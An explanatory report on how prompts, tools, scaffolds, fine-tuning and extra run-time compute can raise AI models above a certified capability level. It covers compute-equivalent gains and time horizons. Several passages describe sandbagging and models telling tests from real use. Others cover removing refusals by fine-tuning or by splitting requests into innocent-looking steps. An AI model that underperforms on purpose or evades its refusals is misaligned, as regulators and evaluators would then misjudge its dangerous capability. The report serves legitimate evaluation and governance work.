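# How far post-training enhancements can raise an AI model above its certified capability level

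## What does certifying a model's capability involve, and what can change afterwards?

One proposal for governing advanced AI would let companies build and sell systems only up to the level of capability that current assurance methods can certify. They would have to wait for the methods to improve before going further. Assurance methods are the tests, inspections and written safety arguments that a developer or an outside body uses to show that a system is acceptably safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith compares the case with nuclear power and commercial flight. If a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable for the law to forbid that work unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. An earlier essay in the same series defines a developer's "capability frontier"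 as the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and its "safety range" as the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. Carlsmith's aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

Parts of such a regime exist on paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists capability thresholds in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and recommends that third parties judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. It does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do, although an earlier version of the policy contained a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Taking control* (2023) proposed compulsory safety evaluations and a worldwide cap on the computing used in training.

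Any scheme of this sort needs someone to certify that a given model is no more capable than a stated level. An assessor can certify this only under test conditions, but in use the model is combined with whatever prompts, tools, surrounding software and computing power people have added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Carlsmith's account concerns systems, since it counts the access and tools given to an AI as part of its power. A certificate for the model alone therefore covers only part of what has to stay inside the safety range.

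### From training to a test score

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. Once training stops, the model is in practice a very large file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it.

The network works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The computation this takes is run-time compute (also called inference or test-time compute), and people usually measure it in tokens.

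The developer first pretrains the network by feeding it a very large body of text and other data and adjusting the weights step by step so that its predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text but follows instructions unreliably. The developer then fine-tunes it, using far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can decide which answers are better.

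The *International AI Safety Report* uses "base model" only for the product of pretraining. A broader definition is more useful for judging later gains, in which the base model is whatever trained network someone goes on to enhance. Today that network has usually already had a good deal of fine-tuning.

Certification begins with a capability assessment. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides this assessment into four steps. To see how they fit together, suppose a regulator worries about models that break into computer networks.

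1. The assessor specifies the harm to measure, here successful break-ins.
2. Since nobody wants to test on real victims, the assessor builds a substitute task: 100 practice machines, each with a planted flaw.
3. The assessor tries to get the best performance out of the model on those machines.
4. From the result, the assessor estimates what the model could do to real networks.

The third step involves several choices that are not visible in the score alone. The assessor needs a scaffold, which is a program that passes the task description to the model, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and determines when to stop. The assessor also needs a token budget, which limits how much the system may read and write on each machine, and a scoring rule, because a model that gets five attempts at each machine will break into more of them than a model that gets one. If the model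 succeeds on 30 machines and the regulator has set the danger threshold at 50, the model passes and becomes a certified model.

Real thresholds are rarely so precise. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show whether a model has crossed such a threshold. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for AI developers, uses test scores as thresholds and sets them conservatively because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

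The score of 30 shows that the model can break into at least 30 machines, but a more skilful operator might have got it into 60. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) advises treating measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the damage a model will do in a particular deployment. A certificate needs the upper bound, so the assessor must also argue that nobody will get the model to do much more than it did in the test.

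Elicitation supports this argument. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as the practices that uncover the full range of what people can use a model to achieve. The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

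Tests can also overstate a model's capability. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests than in practical work, partly because some models were trained on the test questions. This matters a great deal to customers, but for a capability cap the dangerous error is understatement, because a model above the cap could pass.

### What people can change after the test

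A post-training enhancement is any change after a model's main training that raises what it can do. Developers build many enhancements into a product before anyone assesses it, and these don't undermine its certificate. Enhancements left out of the assessment can, because they may raise the model above its certified level. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training techniques and extra computing at run time, and less from larger models alone. Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data for fine-tuning. Run-time computing is a useful sixth type, though the types overlap.

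Prompting changes only the model's input text. For example, a user might put a few solved problems before the real one or ask the model to work step by step.

A tool is an outside program that the model can call. To use a calculator, the model writes out the sum in an agreed format, the calculator works out the answer, and the scaffold inserts it into the text. Adding a tool may or may not change the model's weights. A user can often explain the tool in the prompt, but Toolformer, a small language model described by Davidson and colleagues, was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar.

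Scaffolding can do much more than run an assessor's test. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in 2023, prompts GPT-4 to create sub-tasks, prioritise them, store them in a memory and carry them out. GPT-4 still only continues text, but AutoGPT turns those continuations into a long piece of work.

A simpler method is to choose among several answers. The user asks the model the same question many times and submits the most common answer. A more elaborate version uses a verifier, a network that rates each answer. In one such method, the researchers made the verifier by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which requires access to the weights even though the original model doesn't change.

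Fine-tuning can continue after the main training, for example on scientific papers with their mathematical notation preserved. A variant called distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a student's certificate may become invalid after the student is trained on answers collected from another company's model.

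Increasing run-time compute may only require raising the token limit, for example by letting the model use 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, instead of the 5,000 the assessor allowed, before it answers.

| Enhancement | Changes the base model's weights? | Needs access to the weights? | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | No | Anyone who can use the model |
| Tools | Only if someone trains the model to use them | Only for that training | Anyone who can connect a program to the model |
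| Scaffolding | No | No | Anyone who can connect a program to the model |
| Choosing among answers | No | Only to fine-tune a copy as a verifier | Anyone who can pay for repeated answers |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | The developer, holders of open weights, a thief; a customer only where the developer sells it as a service |
| More run-time compute | No | No | Customers up to the developer's limits; anyone with the weights up to the limits of their hardware |

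The developer knows the model best, can do everything in the table, and is the party most likely to do so soon after a test. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists two sources of later gains, namely continued improvement by the developer before the next round of evaluation and malicious or reckless outsiders. People within a developer may also have different aims. Anthropic's policy deals separately with misuse through the company's products, theft of the weights, and insiders who might alter a model or who have internal tools with fewer restrictions.

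A customer who can only send text to a model over an interface and receive text back can still use most of the enhancements in the table, but the developer can watch the traffic, limit its volume and withdraw the service. The developer has none of these controls over someone who downloads open weights, meaning weights that a developer has published, and cannot recall the file. Someone who steals the weights has the same technical freedom. Both also avoid the cost of pretraining, which few organisations can afford, and pay only for enhancing the model, which is much cheaper.

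### Removing refusals

Some changes make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Developers fine-tune their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines every break-in task scores zero on the regulator's 100 machines. A little more fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The score then rises sharply, although the model already had the knowledge and skill it needed. Users sometimes get the same result without access to the weights, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

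Estimates of how much enhancements add should not count this jump as a gain in capability, and certifiers should test models without the refusals. METR (2024), in example guidelines for assessors, classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, along with false statements by a model that it cannot use the internet and cases where a model does half a task and suggests that somebody else finish it. Redwood Research describes the usual solution, which is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model that the developer has trained to comply with every request. A certificate that relies on refusals certifies a safeguard, which anyone willing to make the effort can remove if the model's weights are open.

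### Three gaps between the score and what the model can do

People use "elicitation gap" loosely for any case where an assessment understates what the same model can do when used better. The shortfall has three causes, which need different remedies.

A test can miss an ability that the model already has. In the invented case, perhaps the scaffold cut off the instructions on several machines, or a time limit stopped the run too early. METR would have the assessor repair such faults and run the task again, or count the run as a success. With the faults repaired, the model breaks into 36 machines. A test can also miss an ability because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. This is much harder to repair. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

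Other ability is reachable with methods that existed on the day of the test but the assessor did not use. For example, a published scaffold was better than the assessor's, or the assessor could not afford ten times the token budget. With the better scaffold and the larger budget, the model reaches 45. Money, labour and access can close this gap, and Redwood Research suggests judging whether it is closed by comparing the assessor's team with the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists.

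Nobody can draw out the remaining ability until somebody invents a new method. A year after the certificate is issued, a researcher publishes a new kind of scaffold, and with it the model breaks into 55 machines. The model is now over the threshold, though its weights have not changed since the test. Even the most diligent assessor could not have discovered this. Redwood Research admits that a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and confines its main argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. Where they change, it recommends forecasting and repeated testing, which help only while the weights remain secure on the developer's servers. Davidson and colleagues would add a safety margin by starting protective measures below the level judged dangerous.

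An assessor who watches a model fail often cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or nobody has yet found how to elicit it. Certifying a capability requires making this distinction, but in 2024 METR was making it largely by judgement. Its guidelines separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, but a "real" failure may reflect either a limit of the network or a scaffold that nobody has yet built. METR also had no experimental confirmation that its categories behave as expected, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

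## How can gains from different enhancements be put on one scale?

In the previous section's hypothetical test, a new scaffold raised the model's score from 45 practice machines to 55. Another enhancement might add four points to a mathematics score, and a third might let a model finish a day-long programming job it previously left unfinished. To compare these gains, or estimate how large the next one will be, an assessor needs a common unit. The usual candidates are percentage points on a test, extra training compute, and the length of the tasks a system can finish.

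Percentage points are the simplest scale, and nearly every paper reports them. If a regulator's threshold is itself a test score, they also determine whether a model passes. But gains in points on different tests can't be compared directly. Ten points on MATH, a set of hard competition problems, may represent much more or much less progress than ten points on a multiple-choice quiz, and some tests don't use percentages.

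On the same test, a one-point gain is also worth more at some scores than at others. A model that goes from 50% to 51% eliminates one in fifty of its failures, while a model that goes from 94% to 95% eliminates one in six. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which compares scaffolds, therefore converts each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale the step from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. The conversion accounts for the ceiling at 100% but not for differences in difficulty between tests.

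### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as the common unit. Within a family of models, more training compute raises scores on a wide range of tests in a fairly regular way, so one can ask how much of it would have bought the same improvement as the enhancement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and define it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
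2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p∗.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to reach p∗.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

In the invented test, C′ is the training compute the model would have needed to break into 55 machines with the old scaffold. If C′ is ten times the compute the developer actually used, the new scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The definition assumes that the developer trains every model "compute-optimally", with the balance of model size and data that gives the best score for a given amount of compute.

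The third step is the hard one, because training a whole series of models just to find C′ would be very expensive. One shortcut is to look for a larger plain model that the smaller, enhanced model outscores. The ratio of their training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. The other is to fit a curve to the scores of several plain models and read C′ off it. The simplest curve is log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b:

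p = a + b · log₁₀ C

The enhanced score lies on the same line at C′, so p∗ = a + b · log₁₀ C′. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives p∗ − p = b · log₁₀(C′/C), and therefore

C′/C = 10^((p∗ − p)/b)

Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to an improved way of training a verifier, which rates answers. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points on a mathematics test. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher than a smaller one. Eight points is two-fifths of 20, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200 to the power 0.4, or about 8.

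The Toolformer estimate uses the other shortcut. Toolformer is GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), further trained to use tools. GPT-J's original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The tool training ran for 2,000 steps of 128 text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 260 million tokens in total. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates. GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

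On a set of question-answering tests, the largest model Toolformer beat had about seven times its compute, so the gain there was above 7. In translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translation system, so the gain was 1. GPT-3 is larger than GPT-J, but it also has different training data and a somewhat different design, either of which could account for part of the gap.

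### The 2023 review

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to enhancements of all five of their types in December 2023. They ran no experiments. They took one published paper for each enhancement, looked for cases where a smaller enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and generally kept the highest gain on each test. This selection from their results shows how much the figures vary:

| Enhancement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost, as a multiple of the original |
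|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Above 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Above 9 on many tests | None | About 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Above 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
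| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Solution choice | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better selection of programs in AlphaCode | Solution choice | About 6 on a programming test | About 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on science tests; above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

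Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. In a summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues put the typical range at 5 to 30 on the relevant tests. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, so a one-time cost of 0.1% would be $50,000.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, but about half of the enhancements in the table need extra compute at run time instead. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this. LATS let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 on the programming test, but used about 80 times as much run-time compute. That may not matter to someone who needs one working program, but it certainly would to a company that serves millions of customers.

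These results come from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and developers now routinely use many of the techniques when they train and deploy models. A 2023 gain above 26 from adding examples to a prompt is weak evidence of how much the same technique would improve a model from 2026.

### Where the measure breaks down

The largest gain in the review is for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had taken 67 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 67. To estimate the gain itself, Davidson and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve, which gave 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 when Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, the gain from the same combination was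 6.

Minerva's estimated gain, equivalent to a millionfold increase in training, is not credible, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausible. They arise because b, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, is in the denominator of the formula's exponent, so a small b makes the gain very large. If tenfold compute adds ten points in the break-in test, the new scaffold, which also adds ten, has a gain of 10. If tenfold compute adds only two points, the same scaffold has a gain of 10⁵, or 100,000, even though it breaks into the same 55 machines. A very high figure may therefore reflect a powerful enhancement, or a test on which extra training hardly helps.

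The arithmetic gives meaningless results when larger models do worse than smaller ones. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with step-by-step prompting on a set of algebra questions, where a 175-billion-parameter model scored below a 52-billion-parameter one. Their method returned a gain of 0.05, as if the prompting had removed 95% of the training, even though it had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

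Agents raise a different difficulty, because C′ does not exist for tasks such as browsing a website or operating laboratory equipment. A bare language model cannot do these however long its developer trains it. Lifland, Becker and Campos write in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access at any job that requires acting on the internet. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many of the scaffolds they described.

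A plain model may be unable to match some scaffolds, even on text-only tasks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no model in the class it studies can reproduce the search that some scaffolds carry out if the model may write only a short chain of reasoning before answering. In the paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded system of the same size performed worse than that system. Larger models, or models with room for longer reasoning, could narrow or close the gap. Whether C′ exists may therefore depend on how many tokens the plain model is allowed, which the definition does not specify.

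The estimated gain also depends on the comparison model. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so it performed worse than it should have for its compute, and an enhanced smaller model could match it more easily. This inflated the gain of above 9 for step-by-step prompting. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, leaving aside the meaningless result for algebra. Part of the drop came from the tests, which involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

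Researchers who propose an enhancement also choose the tests they present it on, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when it makes the enhancement look good. The clearest case is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its gain was above 3,900 when human judges rated how well it followed instructions, but its training had optimised for those ratings. It gained nothing on many standard language tests.

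Finally, the gain can change with the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well. A gain measured on a 6-billion-parameter model therefore can't simply be applied to one a hundred times larger. The gain itself also becomes ambiguous, because the extra compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one may differ from the compute a developer saves by training a smaller model and enhancing it.

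Davidson and colleagues conclude that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pretraining. That range seems fair for good enhancements on tests that suit them. The second set of prompting estimates suggests the gain could be much smaller on an ordinary test chosen in advance.

### Whether gains multiply

A deployed system usually combines several enhancements. If their gains multiplied, Toolformer (20x), examples in the prompt (26x) and a verifier (26x) would together be equivalent to 13,520 times as much training compute. GPT-3 with all three would then match a model trained with about 200 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues therefore suspected diminishing returns, but they found few papers that reported gains both separately and in combination.

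One of the few detailed records concerns AlphaCode, a system that writes a thousand or more candidate programs for each problem. Its developers added six enhancements one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The fourth and fifth enhancements produced most of the increase, and three of the others lowered the score slightly. A smaller model with all six still beat the billion-parameter model without them, for a combined gain of about 6.

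The obvious explanation is that enhancements overlap. If a calculator has already corrected a model's arithmetic, a verifier that catches arithmetic errors adds nothing. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) shows a related effect in an experiment where a strong model wrote scaffolds to help weaker ones work out what different people in a story believe. The best scaffold raised the score from 0.489 to 0.912. But scaffolds helped less as the model using them got stronger, because there were fewer correctable errors and the scaffold could disturb answers that were already right.

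Training can also provide what a scaffold used to. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that developers now train models directly to recover from failed steps and to decide when a result is good enough. In its experiments on machine-learning work, adding elaborate structure to a plain coding agent often made the results worse. If the hypothesis is right, multiplying a fine-tuning gain by a scaffolding gain would count the same improvement twice. Compute requirements, however, often do multiply. If a search multiplies run-time compute by 80, and a verifier used at every step multiplies it by 200, the two together would need 16,000 times the original compute.

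Some evidence points the other way. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make an older scaffold called ReAct redundant. But on a test of questions that require combining several facts, they estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product. This result is fragile because it relies on a line through only two models. Davidson and colleagues, working from the same published scores, also treat the 39-point improvement behind the figure of 400 as the lead of LATS over ReAct, not over a bare model. If they are right, the 400 doesn't measure the gain from LATS alone.

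### Forecasting the total

How gains combine matters most to someone trying to predict them. Lifland and colleagues, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted to know how much more capable a published or stolen model would become as people invented new enhancements for it. Their working definition limited an enhancement to 10% of the original training cost and 100 times the original run-time cost. They called these limits arbitrary, and their data included some enhancements that exceeded the run-time limit, such as the verifier, at 200 times the original run-time cost.

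They started from the gains in the 2023 review, added some of their own, and adjusted them to an imagined "average task". For instance, teaching GPT-3 to browse the web gave a gain of 20 on question answering, which they cut to 8 because browsing helps less with other work. Within each of the five types, they guessed how well each new enhancement would combine with earlier ones and raised its gain to a power between 0 and 1, using lower powers for more overlap. Toolformer had an adjusted gain of 7 but overlapped heavily with web browsing, so they gave it a power of 0.3, and it increased the total for tools from 9 to only 16.

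To combine the types, they sorted the five totals from largest (G₀) to smallest (G₄) and discounted each more heavily than the one before:

total gain = G₀ × G₁^0.6 × G₂^0.36 × G₃^0.216 × G₄^0.13

The totals at the end of 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them would give about 860 million, but the formula gives about 45,000.

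They repeated the calculation for earlier dates and found that the total had grown about tenfold a year. They ask readers not to take this number too seriously, and there is good reason for caution because the constant of 0.6 is a guess. Growth would be about fourfold a year with a constant of 0.3 and about fortyfold with 0.8. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how well gains combine, which nobody had measured.

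Tenfold a year would also be fast compared with other kinds of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance, all around three- or fourfold a year. Part of the difference may arise because later enhancements tended to use more run-time compute. Lifland and colleagues did not correct for this, although they thought that enhancements missing from their data might roughly cancel the error.

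They also doubted that any such trend could continue indefinitely for one model. They argued that no enhancement was likely to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. By the end of the project, they had come to think that the compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws", and they tentatively recommended that future work track performance directly.

### Newer estimates for reasoning models and agents

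Few researchers have estimated compute-equivalent gains since then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* cites a tenfold gain on three science and mathematics tests for reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering.

Agents have no bare-model baseline, so Gundlach and colleagues compare one scaffold with another, as Davidson and colleagues had suggested, and measure the difference in cost. They used a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one designed for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so they equate such a switch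 with roughly two years of progress.

The figure is a best case, and it depends on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. A worse baseline would have made every alternative look better. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their tests too closely to be much use elsewhere. More importantly for a capability cap, getting the same result for less money doesn't make the result better, so a hundredfold saving matters only if cost was what kept an attacker from succeeding.

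### Time horizon

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The AI usually takes much less time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because no single benchmark could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success, P, as the human time t increases:

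ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(ln h − ln t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than h and would be a quarter of it if β were 1.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

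On this scale, the size of an enhancement is the model's horizon with it divided by the horizon without it. This ratio can also be converted into months of progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of the best models now doubles about every 3.6 months, so a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would be equal to about 3.6 months of progress.

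In a February note, METR (2026) used time horizons to test whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Neither did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled its data to check the role of chance, Claude Code beat METR's version of ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the outcome, in 50.7% of the samples. Codex won in 14.5% of samples against Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold that generates and rates several possible actions before each step.

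Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Both findings can be correct, since the tasks and baseline scaffolds differed. But an assessor who relied on only one would misjudge how much a commercial scaffold can add.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a compute-equivalent gain, and it doesn't require a bare model that can do the task. But it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained technical problems that a program can score, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged task set in January, the estimates changed, but most stayed within their earlier margins of error.

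The measure also stops working when systems can do nearly every task in the set. By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models can now finish technical tasks that take a person about a working week, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An enhancement could greatly lengthen the horizon on technical tasks without improving a model's performance on work like evaluation design.

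Another weakness is that the time horizon doesn't fully specify how many tokens, or how much computing for experiments, a system may use, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a July note. This matters when a system is still improving once it has cost as much as a human worker. Scoring each run as a pass or a fail also discards information about partial success.

METR proposes an alternative called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar than the AI. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR then spent more than $10,000 on AI agents and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. Most of that money went on experiments that the agents probably ran inefficiently, but METR didn't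 think a more efficient scaffold would change the result much, because the agents' progress had levelled off. An enhancement would raise the horizon much only if it let the agents keep finding improvements past the point where they now get stuck.

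## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolding add?

People will probably try prompts, tools and scaffolds first on a certified model, because these enhancements don't require access to the weights. When researchers have run the same model on the same test with different scaffolds, its scores have differed by anywhere from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Much of the variation in these results comes from which scaffolds they compared.

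### How a scaffold works

A scaffold calls the model repeatedly and acts on what it writes. Suppose the system has to break into one of the practice machines in the regulator's invented test:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is the text the model will read. It contains the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next action, such as a command that lists the machine's open network ports.
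3. The scaffold checks the format of the command, runs it and captures the output.
4. It adds the output to the record, shortening it if necessary, and calls the model again. The model might now write a command that tests one of the ports for a known flaw.
5. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or the system reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

The model has no memory between calls except what the scaffold gives it. If the scaffold cuts an early clue from the record, the model can no longer use it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six parts: observation, context, control of the loop, action, stored state and verification. Changing any of them can change the score.

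Small error rates matter a great deal in a long loop. If a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises that of the whole task from 37% to 90%.

A scaffold can produce that improvement without a better model. Suppose it runs a check after every step and returns any error message to the model, and that this repairs nine errors in ten. A step that used to fail 1% of the time now fails 0.1% of the time. How much this helps depends on how reliable the model was to begin with:

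| Reliability per step | Success on 100 steps | Success with nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 0.6% |
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

The same scaffold adds almost nothing for the weakest model, more than 50 points for the third and only about 9 for the best. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the best model falls back to 37% alone and 90% with repairs. Real tasks are messier, because some steps don't matter and a weak model may not understand an error message. Still, a similar pattern appears in several of the experiments.

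ReAct is essentially this loop. In Triframe, one call to the model first gives strategic advice, several parallel calls then propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. This could stop a bad command before it does harm, but it also uses extra tokens, which can raise scores by themselves.

Commercial coding scaffolds can be simple. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as similar to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents (separate runs with their own instructions) to search code or plan. Both use much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

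### METR's 2024 baseline

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much capability a modest extra elicitation effort would uncover. It ran agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 families. General assistant questions, difficult science questions and numerical estimates made up more than half of the weight. Other tasks involved repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, or keeping a process alive while another program tried to shut it down. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

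It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The basic version read actions out of the model's text and could only run Bash commands and Python code.
- The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- The third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, along with better prompts.
- The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and chose the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning the same underlying model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

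OpenAI's post-training raised the share of tasks GPT-4 completed with the basic scaffold from 5% (±2 points) for the pretrained version to 30% (±6 points) for the June 2023 release. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's scaffolding, tools and reward model then raised the score to 38% (±6 points), but that increase was not statistically significant.

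METR also adapted two public scaffolds, ReAct and AutoGPT, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model. It was apparently easier to lose capability by choosing a scaffold carelessly than to gain much by choosing one carefully.

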